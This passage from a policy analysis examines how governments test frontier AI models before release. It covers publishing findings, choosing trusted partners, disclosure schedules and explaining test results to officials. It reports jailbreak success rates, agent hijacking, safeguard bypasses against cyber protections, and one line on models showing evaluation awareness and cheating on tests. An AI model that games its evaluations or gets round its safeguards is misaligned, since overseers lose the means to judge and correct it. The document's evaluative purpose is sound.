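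The pause was partial. On 23 July, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included the model's success rate at turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks, alongside other models' rates. CAISI also still consults on methods, and in November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comment on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people perform a task.

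Confidentiality might explain delays and redactions in reporting on American models, but not publishing on Kimi K3 while releasing nothing about them. The different treatment has some justification, since American developers hand over unreleased products under confidentiality agreements, whereas anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so keeping the results secret protects less. But UK AISI tests the same American models under its own agreements and publishes results.

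Critics also fear that evaluation findings could be softened to suit the industry. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, cites two former officials who said staff at the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Publishing the findings would offer some protection, because officials would find it harder to alter a result that outside experts could compare with their own tests.

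Congress is not guaranteed access to the findings either. Hickok points out that the June order requires no unclassified summaries for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for legislators.

| System | Rules | Participants | Findings | Reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (UK AISI) | Partly open: selection factors public, methods confidential | Mostly open | Partly open: selected results | Not applicable, since it cannot block a release | Not applicable |
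| European Union | Open | Mostly open | Mostly closed: full reports to officials, summaries in some cases | The Commission owes them to the developer | EU courts |
| California | Open | Open | Partly open: the developer's own summaries, with explained redactions | Not applicable, since the state approves nothing | State courts, if the attorney general seeks a penalty |
| New York, from January 2027 | Open | Open | Partly open: the developer's own disclosures | Not applicable, since the state approves nothing | State courts, if the state seeks a penalty |
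| China | Mostly open on paper | Open for approved services | Closed | Closed to the public and sometimes unclear to applicants | Only general administrative law |
| US federal government | Mostly closed | Mostly closed | Closed for American models | Closed | No right under the June order |

The scale measures only what people can see. China scores higher than the US federal government on rules and participants, but its process enforces censorship, and publishing the requirements doesn't make them fair. California looks open partly because its job is easier than the federal government's, since it never has to explain why it stopped a model.

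### How the drug regulator gives its reasons

Agencies that review products before release can protect trade secrets and still explain their decisions. When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must by law publish the main documents behind the decision within 30 days. These include a summary of each scientific discipline's conclusions and any important disagreements between the company and the reviewers or among the reviewers. The agency blacks out trade secrets, such as manufacturing details, and publishes the rest.

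When the FDA refuses to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the problems it must fix. For a long time the FDA generally kept these letters private unless it later approved the drug. In July 2025 it released more than 200 of them. In September 2025 it added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly.

In a 2015 BMJ study, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the agency compared 61 refusal letters with the press releases that companies issued about them. The press releases covered only 93 of the letters' 687 statements, or about 14%. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one of the matching press releases mentioned the higher death rate.

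The public depends on AI developers for CAISI's findings about American models. These developers may be more candid than drug companies, but the drug letters suggest that a company describing a regulator's views can leave out most of the criticism without saying anything false.

Under the FDA's practice, the order of 12 June would have been a public letter with a few lines removed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have written that a company had shown a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards, described the kind of help the model then gave, and listed what Anthropic had to do to end the restriction. Anthropic later described its fix in public without explaining the method.

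Some AI findings need a publication delay that drug reviews don't. Unlike knowledge of a drug's side effects, a detailed cyber finding might help someone attack a hospital. Publishing an unapproved drug's faults also puts few people at risk because the drug is mostly unavailable, but trusted partners may already have access to a restricted model, or it may have been public for days, as Fable 5 was.

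The FDA also has more time. Its standard review of a new drug takes about ten months after it accepts the application, and the drug doesn't change during the review. An AI review may last 30 days, and the developer may still be training the model. Expecting hundreds of pages of analysis on the day of release would be unrealistic, but a two-page statement of reasons seems manageable.

The biggest difference is that Congress has given the FDA a duty to publish but has given none to the officials who review AI models. The FDA's legal basis for publishing refusal letters is weaker, because one of its regulations generally keeps even the existence of an unapproved application confidential unless the company has disclosed it. An AI law could avoid that problem by stating from the start what the regulator must publish about a refusal.

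The FDA mostly reviews trials that companies run, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars itself and shares the data with the public, as ABC News notes. Like the highway agency, CAISI runs its own tests, so it could publish the results without waiting for a developer to write them up.

### Who should get a model early

Trusted partners raise the opposite problem, because the government gives them an advantage instead of imposing a restriction. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight* calls the defenders' head start a "window of opportunity", but it is also worth money. A security company with a two-month start could find flaws its rivals can't, fix them for customers and win the rivals' contracts.

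Nobody outside the process knows how officials choose which organisations get access. De Mooy estimates that roughly 100 had it by August, and calls the arrangement industrial policy without accountability. She expects smaller companies, researchers and civil society groups to lose out because they are in no position to negotiate. There is no public evidence that officials have rewarded friends or punished critics. But without criteria, officials couldn't prove that a selection was fair, and would run little risk if it wasn't.

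The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to write public criteria, consulting the National Security Agency and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The full proposal appears in Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. A trusted partner would have to:

- contribute to a critical infrastructure sector and name a specific use for the model
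- have enough security to protect its access
- bring a public benefit that matches the commercial advantage it gains
- log its use of the model and accept responsibility for it

Being a customer of the developer would not disqualify an organisation, but it couldn't be the basis for choosing it. NIST would invite public comment on a draft, and officials would re-examine each partner periodically. The federation estimates that the criteria would cost $2.5 million to write and less than $1 million a year to maintain. Its other proposal, independent assessors, would cost far more, at an estimated $30 million to $75 million in the first year.

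CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021 to bring government and industry together, but never published clear criteria for membership. The first members were mostly large technology and security companies, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. CISA's own advisory committee eventually told it to be clearer about the requirements and how to join.

Criteria might also have helped in the dispute over which organisations could use Mythos. Anthropic could have screened new partners against a written security standard before giving them access, and the two sides could have argued about whether those partners met the standard rather than about trust.

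The federation's criteria would sometimes be hard to apply. A rural hospital, one of the operators the June order is specifically meant to help, easily meets the first requirement but may have only two IT staff and fail the second. A large bank would meet both but needs less help. One solution is to give access to a well-protected security provider that serves many small hospitals, and to require it to pass on the fixes at a fair price. The third requirement is even harder to apply because there is no common unit for comparing a bank's profit with the public's safety. Officials would have to use judgement, and they could write a short reason for each choice so that an auditor could look for patterns.

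The government can publish its selection criteria without naming the partners, and officials have good reason to withhold the names before a model's general release. Until then, it could publish the number of partners in each sector, the number of applicants it rejected and the grounds for rejection. It could name the partners after the general release, when their access is no longer worth stealing, unless a partner has a specific security reason to object.

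The federation wanted the criteria in place before officials chose any partners. It is too late for that, because officials were already clearing partners in June. They could still apply published criteria to existing partners at the next review.

### A disclosure schedule for one model

Suppose a developer gives the government an imaginary model called Kestrel on 1 March. By 12 March, Kestrel has broken into a hardened test server in nine of 20 attempts and found 14 previously unknown flaws in widely used programs. The testers tell the programs' makers about the flaws the same day. Trusted partners receive Kestrel on 31 March.

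The makers fix 11 flaws by 15 May. The developer releases Kestrel to everyone on 1 June, with filters that block this kind of search. The makers fix two more flaws on 5 June. The last flaw is in industrial controllers that power companies will need a year to replace.

| Audience and time | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The public, on release day (1 June) | The dates of the review, the version tested and the agencies involved; the kinds of skill tested; the nine-in-20 result and its limits; what the developer changed and any conditions on release, with reasons; the number of trusted partners by sector; the fact that three of 14 flaws remain open |
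| The public, after patches (from 14 June) | The names of the repaired programs, a description of each flaw, the dates of the report and the fix, and the names of partners that agree |
| Cleared legislators only | The controller flaw and the plan for replacing the equipment; the classified threshold and Kestrel's score against it; the full list of partners; serious disagreements among the testers |
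| Nobody outside the review and the repair work | Working attack code, prompts that still defeat the safeguards, the model's weights and training secrets, and personal data that turned up in testing |

The dates follow Project Zero's timetable. Details of the first 11 flaws come out on 14 June, 30 days after the last of them is fixed, and details of the next two on 5 July. The 90-day deadline falls on 10 June, when only the controller flaw is still unfixed. An official who wants to keep that flaw secret for longer should have to sign an extension, give a reason and set a new date. Otherwise, keeping a flaw secret until it is patched could mean keeping it secret indefinitely when a manufacturer is slow.

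Disclosure needs the most care on release day. Telling the public that three flaws remain open invites people to look for them, some of whom will use Kestrel to help. Leaving the number out would be worse for defenders, who would have no reason to watch their systems more closely that week. The statement should therefore give the number of open flaws but not name the affected products. A separate problem is how to word the nine-in-20 result so that nobody mistakes it for a 45% chance of disaster.

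The public also needs some assurance that officials won't quietly rewrite the technical report before releasing it. On 1 June the agency could publish a cryptographic hash of the report, a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from the text. Anyone who later receives the full report can run the same formula and check that the strings match, since changing even one word would produce a different string. The agency should add some random text to the report first, so that nobody can test guesses about its contents against the hash. Because parts of the report will stay secret, the agency would need a separate hash for each part, so that readers can check the parts it releases.

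"Cleared legislators" means something slightly different in each country. Members of the US Congress can receive classified information because of the office they hold, but their staff need clearances. In practice, a few committees would see the third row of the table. They couldn't discuss the controller flaw in public, but they could ask why replacing the equipment takes a year and find money to speed it up.

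Some security researchers would object to the last row because they often publish working attack code after a patch so that defenders can check that the patch works. This is reasonable for ordinary flaws, but many organisations install patches months late, and Kestrel's code would be ready for attackers to use against them. The agency could instead give the code privately to vetted defenders, perhaps through GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for vulnerabilities.

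A schedule is of little use if officials can ignore it. De Mooy suggests that an agency should have to notify Congress or an inspector general, an official who investigates the agency from within, if it fails to report. She also suggests that the government keep a public log of extensions and publish yearly statistics on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. If the failures continued, the agency's authority to run the review would lapse until Congress renewed it.

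Even a justified secret may not last. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, a model with Kestrel's skills could be free to download between October and the end of the year. Its users might then find the controller flaw themselves, at least five months before the power companies expect to finish replacing the equipment.

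## Explaining the findings to policymakers

Even a fully published result can mislead an official who mistakes a 45% success rate in a laboratory for a 45% chance of disaster. Getting from a test score to a decision requires four judgements: what the model can do, what harm that could enable, how likely the harm is, and how much a delay or a new safeguard would reduce it. Testers can make the first judgement fairly well, but the others also require people who know about criminals, hospitals and power grids.

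### From a score to a decision

The Chinese company Moonshot announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI ran it ten times on The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network they had used for earlier models.

| Judgement | What officials could say about Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Score | It completed the attack in one of ten attempts |
| Capability | It can take over a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it access |
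| Possible harm | Theft or disruption at organisations with networks like that |
| Likelihood | Unknown, because the test doesn't show how many criminals would try or how often they would get access |
| Effect of a delay | None after 27 July, when Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model |

A model can lead in one skill and trail in another, though people often treat a score in one skill as a measure of everything. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Six days later, NIST published the joint British and American assessment, which found Kimi K3 significantly below the leading models at cyberattacks. In 41 tasks on a component of the Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the most cyber-capable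 models did so in 20 tasks on average.

Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that White House adviser David Sacks called Kimi K3's first place on a coding leaderboard "concerning" while arguing for a hands-off approach to regulation. But a leaderboard can't show whether regulation is slowing American companies. Someone who wanted stricter reviews could cite the same ranking as evidence that dangerous models will arrive sooner.

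News coverage of the joint assessment shows how much a reader's impression depends on which result comes first. TechInformed's headline was *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, while The Decoder's was *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Both are accurate, but a minister who saw only one would be alarmed or reassured depending on which it was.

People also mistake success rates for probabilities of real attacks. In October, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had completed three of 13 attack scenarios "at least once" in tests by the security firm Irregular. A model that gets many attempts at each scenario can complete three of them while failing nearly every time, so this result doesn't mean that 23% of GLM-5.3's attacks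 succeed.

### What officials understand by "likely"

In 1951 US intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind. He wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Some organisations now attach fixed numerical ranges to probability words such as "likely". US intelligence agencies use the scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, has its own.

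| Term | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (IPCC: virtually certain) | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance (IPCC: about as likely as not) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance (IPCC: exceptionally unlikely) | 1–5% | 0–1% |

The scales that American intelligence analysts and climate scientists use to put probabilities into words differ even in ordinary cases. An intelligence analyst would call an event with a 60% chance "likely", while a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not".

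A fixed scale helps only if readers know it. Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked people in 24 countries to put numbers on the probability words in sentences from IPCC reports. Their answers were closer to 50% than the scientists had intended, so both strong warnings and strong reassurances came across as weaker than they were meant to be. Printing the numerical range beside the word improved understanding in every sample.

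Readers also interpret probability terms more accurately when the numeric range appears in the same sentence. Wintle and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements containing the probability terms used by American intelligence agencies. With no explanation, readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 32% of the time on average. With the range in brackets in the sentence, they matched 66% of the time. Neither a link to the full table nor a box that appeared when readers pointed at the term helped substantially. A scale in an appendix will therefore probably do little to help a busy minister interpret the terms.

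Officials sometimes leave out numbers and ranges because they fear looking unsure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested whether disclosing uncertainty reduces trust, using five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from verbal statements, such as a warning that the true figure could be higher or lower, rather than from numerical ranges.

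Those readers were members of the public looking at subjects such as immigration and global warming. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) studied a more relevant group, national security professionals, in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. Professionals who were given probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information than those who were given them in words. But when participants estimated the probabilities themselves, using numbers made overconfidence worse, especially among the poorest forecasters. Testers should therefore give numbers for what they have measured, but be wary of inventing numerical estimates for anything else.

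A probability also doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. Under the American directive, analysts must state their confidence in a separate sentence from the probability. Readers of a sentence like "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" usually remember only "high" or only "unlikely".

### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are the largest set of findings on AI models that the US government has made public. The first, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

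A model's compliance with malicious requests is good evidence of weak safeguards but poor evidence of harm, because its answers may be useless. The press release also reported that agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to follow a hijacker's instructions, but it gave neither rate. Rates of 1% and 12% would fit that description, and so would 8% and 96%.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew much broader conclusions in the same release, saying that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A legislator could easily mistake these statements for CAISI's technical findings, although they are partly a trade argument.

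#### What "eight months behind" means

Later reports explained their methods better. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the American frontier by about eight months. CAISI used a statistical method from school testing that gives each model a capability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then converted capability into points, so that 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI got the "eight months" by looking back to when American models were at DeepSeek's level.

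The measured gap depends on the choice of tests. On benchmarks that DeepSeek had picked, its model looked about two months behind. CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have trained on. CAISI also reported a result in DeepSeek's favor, that its model cost less to run than the closest American one on five of seven benchmarks.

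"Eight months behind" means that the Chinese model has already reached the level that American models reached eight months earlier, not that officials have eight months to prepare. The figure is also an average across five fields, including mathematics, and the gap in a dangerous skill can be smaller. For cyber skills, AISI found a gap of four to seven months.

#### The GLM-5.2 report

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the easiest of the full reports to use. For each subject, it gives CAISI's overall judgement, CAISI's results and the developer's claims. For example, Z.ai placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the model gave in response to malicious requests, and found that jailbreaks often reduced that detail. The 94% figure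 in the DeepSeek press release lacks this kind of information.

The report is less clear about certainty. CAISI calls GLM-5.2 "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release but doesn't define the word. In the intelligence directive, "probably" means 55% to 80%, and a legislator can't tell whether CAISI meant the same. The error bars show 95% intervals in some charts and one standard error in others, which makes them about half as wide. The captions explain the difference, but a reader who misses them could think some results are twice as precise as they are.

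Two reports also give different scores for the same model without explaining why. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into attacks, with a margin of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 gave GLM-5.2 24% on the same test. A change in the set-up could account for the difference, and a one-line note would have made the reason clear.

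CAISI (2026) published a one-page summary with the full report. The summary compares GLM-5.2's overall abilities to those of GPT-5.2 and its cyber skills to those of Claude Opus 4.6. These comparisons help engineers, but most legislators would learn more from a sentence about what a criminal could do with such a model.

#### The missing censorship results

Critics in Congress have complained about what CAISI leaves out. In an August 2026 letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna (2026) noted that the administration, in its own AI Action Plan, had told CAISI to study both.

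CAISI's reports support his complaint. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. Its 2026 evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no such figures. CAISI's instructions in the Action Plan were to publish these evaluations only "as appropriate", so it may be allowed to leave the figures out. But legislators can't tell whether CAISI stopped running the tests or only stopped publishing the results.

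### Reports on the whole field

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes trends across more than 30 models tested over two years. Testers usually repeated each task ten times per model. The institute warns against reading the results as a forecast and says it may be underestimating what models can do.

Some of the numbers need explaining. The best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, but this is a relative figure. The experts scored 44% on the biology questions, so a score 90% higher is about 84%, not 90% or 134%.

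Another result bears more directly on harm because it measures people's performance rather than models'. Non-experts who used an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory, compared with people who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are not the same as probability. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean a 54% success rate in the AI group, which is 2.7 times as high. Writing a plan is also much easier than carrying it out.

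The UK government's plain-language *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) makes a stronger claim than the report itself. It promises an authoritative picture of what frontier systems "can and cannot currently do", but the institute's tests are much better evidence of what models can do than of what they can't.

The International AI Safety Report has a wider scope. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and AISI coordinated the first interim version in May 2024. The second full edition came out in February 2026, with more than 100 expert contributors and an advisory panel of representatives from over 30 countries and international bodies. The report reviews published research instead of presenting new tests, and it doesn't recommend particular policies.

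The 2026 edition is useful to legislators because it covers both the evidence on each risk and the gaps in that evidence. It warns, for example, that evaluation awareness and cheating have made pre-release tests less reliable. But a yearly review soon goes out of date. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after the 2026 edition was published, so officials dealing with Fable 5 in June could not have relied on the edition's account of cyber risk.

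| Document | Could a legislator tell what the testers did? | How sure they were? | What follows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI press release on DeepSeek, 2025 | In outline | No | The Commerce Secretary's conclusions go beyond the results |
| CAISI report on GLM-5.2, 2026 | Yes | Mostly, apart from "probably" | Little guidance |
| Joint assessment of Kimi K3, 2026 | Yes | Yes, with the limits stated | Partly: it describes the kind of network at risk |
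| UK AISI trends report, 2025 | By type of task, with the riskiest details secret | Mostly | Little guidance |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Only through the studies it reviews | In words, with gaps in the evidence | Options but no recommendations |

### Who needs to know what

A minister who has to decide within days needs one page listing the options, what each would change, and when better evidence will arrive. Assessing a model that quickly is hard. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report 31 days after the model's release, and its much shorter assessment of Kimi K3 took seven days. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major release, according to *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) from the Chinese site 虎嗅网. Three days is enough for some automated tests but leaves little time to check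 whether surprising results are real, so an assessment that fast should come with a date for the corrected version.

Legislators need findings that will still be true after the next model comes out. For example, UK AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attacks on its safeguards, and developers' effort seemed to matter more. Legislators can use this finding when writing a rule, because it means they can't assume that safeguards will improve as models become more capable.

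The operator of a hospital or power grid needs to know which weaknesses the model exploited, whether the attacker was already inside the network, and what to fix first. A national ranking is of little use for this. In The Last Ones, the model starts with access to the network, so the result is a reason for a hospital to limit how far an intruder can get from one stolen account.

Allied governments need enough detail to repeat the test. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 30 October, six weeks after CAISI's. It found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The institute could assess the model itself because anyone can download GLM-5.3. For an unreleased American model, it would have to trust a briefing,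 which should at least include the version tested, the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards.

### Who does the briefing

Legislators often learn about AI in private from companies with something to gain. In November 2026 two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese models. Their report describes classified briefings, closed-door roundtables and consultations with frontier developers, and it has a classified annex (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

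In their foreword, the chairmen write that an American developer found GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks. They don't name the developer, which was Anthropic. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Anthropic's own protected models.

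Legislators should know that Anthropic, which did the test, competes with Z.ai and that the comparison makes Anthropic's own products look safer. Anthropic may still be right, and it published its findings for others to examine. The chairmen follow Anthropic's claim with a NIST finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The NIST finding doesn't confirm Anthropic's claim, though readers could take it that way, because the best open-weight model could still be less capable than Mythos Preview.

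Closed briefings are sometimes necessary, for example when testers need to describe an unfixed flaw. They also let a speaker make claims that the audience cannot check, and Londoño criticised the government for relying on verbal evidence against Fable 5. Anyone giving a closed briefing should leave a written note, classified if necessary, that names the tester, the model version and anyone with a commercial interest in the result.

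Legislatures can also employ their own experts. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology writes short, impartial briefings for members of both houses. Congress had a larger body, the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995. It now relies on the Congressional Research Service and on technology specialists at the Government Accountability Office. These advisers can explain a test and spot a missing error margin, but they don't test unreleased models themselves, so they need someone to give them the results. A committee could ask its adviser to question the developer and the government's testers in the same session, where each would have to answer the other's objections.

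### One result in two briefing notes

Suppose an unreleased model called Heron completes a simulated network attack in three of ten runs. The 95% interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes in ten would happen less than 3% of the time. If it were 65%, three or fewer would be about as rare. A useful note to a minister might read:

> Heron is due for release on 1 April, and you need to decide by Friday whether to ask the developer to give it to hospitals and utilities first. Working alone, Heron took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The true success rate in this test could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The best model now on sale succeeded in none of 10. The network was small and had no security team. Heron started with access to it, and we had switched off the safeguards. A criminal would have to get into a network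 and defeat the safeguards before getting the same help. We have high confidence that Heron can complete this test, but low confidence about how it would do against a well-defended company, because we have not tried that. We can't estimate the number of real attacks. Early access would help hospitals and utilities only if they used the time to fix their systems, and it would keep other users waiting. The developer could instead release Heron on time with stricter limits on cyber requests. We will know on Thursday how well those limits work.

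A misleading note could use the same result:

> Heron can hack into company networks without human help and succeeds 30% of the time. Almost one in three businesses is therefore vulnerable. No other model can do this. Unless we block the release, we should expect serious attacks on hospitals within weeks.

The testers gave Heron access to the network, so it did not hack in. The 30% is a share of attempts on one artificial network, but the second sentence presents it as a share of businesses. The prediction about hospitals has no basis in the test.

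The problem with the claim that no other model can do this is harder to spot. If Heron and its rival were equally good and had three successes between them in 20 runs each, Heron would get all three by luck about one time in ten. Comparing the number of steps each model completed would help show whether Heron is better, and so would more runs. Even if Heron had succeeded in six of 20 runs, the interval for its success rate would be 12% to 54%, which is still wide.

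A note can also be falsely reassuring. "Heron failed in most attempts and has never beaten a defended network" is true, but it leaves out that Heron has never been tested against one. Before sending either kind of note, the testers could give it to a colleague from another department and ask what the 30% is a percentage of.

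## What a review costs in time and what it buys

The minister deciding whether to delay Heron also needs to know the downsides of a delay. A review can have three: extra days before a release, uncertainty about whether and when the release will happen, and the loss to users when officials withdraw a model that those users already rely on.

### The delays of 2026

Government review added few days to model releases in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public after a 13-day preview, but it kept testing the model during that time, so the government's request may have added fewer than 13 days. Official tests of Fable 5 before its launch caused no known delay. GPT-6 Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI announced that it was slowing the release, but the company made that decision itself.

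Withdrawing Fable 5 probably did more harm per day than delaying a new model does. During a delay, customers keep the old model and miss only the improvement, but a withdrawal also forces them to rebuild whatever depended on the model, as Legion LegalTech found. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, though Anthropic's other models limited the damage.

Uncertainty costs businesses money even if officials never withdraw another model. After the June order, the security company Recorded Future advised businesses to keep fallback suppliers and not to build critical work on a single frontier provider. A business that follows this advice pays for a second system it may never need.

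The evidence on foreign buyers is mostly predictions. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* quotes an unnamed industry source who expected foreign customers to "have a harder time committing to purchasing US-made AI". The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the order might be a one-off.

Competitors used the order in their marketing. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". They also count Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 a few days after the order as a response, but Z.ai must have trained the model earlier, so the order can have affected little more than how it was marketed.

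Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. They published that figure less than three weeks after the order, so nearly all of the growth must have come before it, and low prices are a more likely cause. There appears to be no public estimate of the investment or foreign sales that the order cost American companies.

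### When review days add up

A review delays a release only if it lasts longer than the work the developer has to do anyway:

added days = review days − days of overlap with launch preparation

A government review delays a release by the length of the review minus the days that overlap with the developer's own pre-release testing. A 30-day review with 20 days of overlap adds 10 days, and a review that overlaps completely adds none. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent several weeks attacking its own safeguards. Officials can test a model during this kind of work if the developer gives them a nearly final version.

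Two reviews delay a launch longer if one has to wait for the other. Suppose American testers need 30 days, British testers need 15, and the developer wants both sets of results before launch. If 20 days of testing overlap with the developer's other launch preparations, the reviews add 10 days when run side by side and 25 when run one after the other. The White House's September request to keep new models from British testers until US agencies had finished would have forced developers to run the reviews one after the other.

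A fixed delay doesn't accumulate from one release to the next. If a developer plans to release models on days 0, 90, 180 and 270, and each review adds 10 days, the releases move to days 10, 100, 190 and 280. Customers get each model 10 days later, but the developer improves its models as fast as before.

If each review also stops work on the next model for 10 days, the interval between releases grows to 100 days. The releases then come on days 10, 110, 210 and 310, and the fourth is 40 days late. In this way, short reviews could eventually cause a developer to lose its lead.

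The US framework might slow a developer's work on its next model if the reported limit on employees' access applies to the developer's own staff. By June, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company that couldn't use its newest model for 30 days would probably build the next one more slowly. Officials can avoid this by testing a copy while the company's staff keep working with the original.

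### A break-even rule

A simple rule compares the harm a review prevents with the cost of the delay. The review pays for itself if:

*p* × *L* × *r* > *c* × *d*

Here *p* is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, *L* is the loss the flaw would cause, and *r* is the share of that loss the review would prevent. *c* is the cost of each day's delay, and *d* is the number of days the review adds.

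Suppose, using invented figures, that *L* is $50 billion, *r* is 0.3 and *c* is $20 million. A 10-day delay costs $200 million, and the review would avert $15 billion of the loss if there were a flaw. The review is worth its cost if the chance of a flaw is above 200 million ÷ 15 billion, or about 1.3%. This threshold depends heavily on the size of the loss.

| Days added | Break-even chance if the loss is $50 billion | Break-even chance if the loss is $5 billion |
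|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 13% |
| 30 | 4% | 40% |

Nobody knows *p* or *L* well for a new model. The rule is still useful because people who apply it have to say which number they disagree about. A developer that objects to a 30-day delay may think serious flaws are rare, or it may agree that they are common but doubt that government testers would find them.

Each day a review delays a release, everyone who would have used the new model, including hospitals and security teams, loses the extra value it offers over the older one. This loss is not the same as the developer's daily revenue, since most customers keep paying for the older model.

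A review can pass this test and still be too long. Suppose the chance of a flaw is 5%, and extending the delay from 10 days to 30 raises the share of the loss averted from 30% to 35%. The longer review averts an expected $875 million in losses and costs $600 million, so it is worth more than it costs. But the shorter one averts $750 million and costs $200 million, so its net benefit is twice as large. Officials should ask what the last week of testing is likely to find, as well as whether the whole review is worthwhile.

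The rule leaves out several things that could change the answer. It does not count false alarms, in which officials hold back a harmless model, or the losses that uncertainty causes companies whose models are never delayed. It adds up everyone's gains and losses, although the developer bears much of the loss from waiting and people outside the company would suffer most of the harm. An average is a poor guide to a loss so large that society might not recover from it. A delay may only postpone the harm if another company soon releases an equally dangerous model without safeguards.

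### How much of a lead there is to lose

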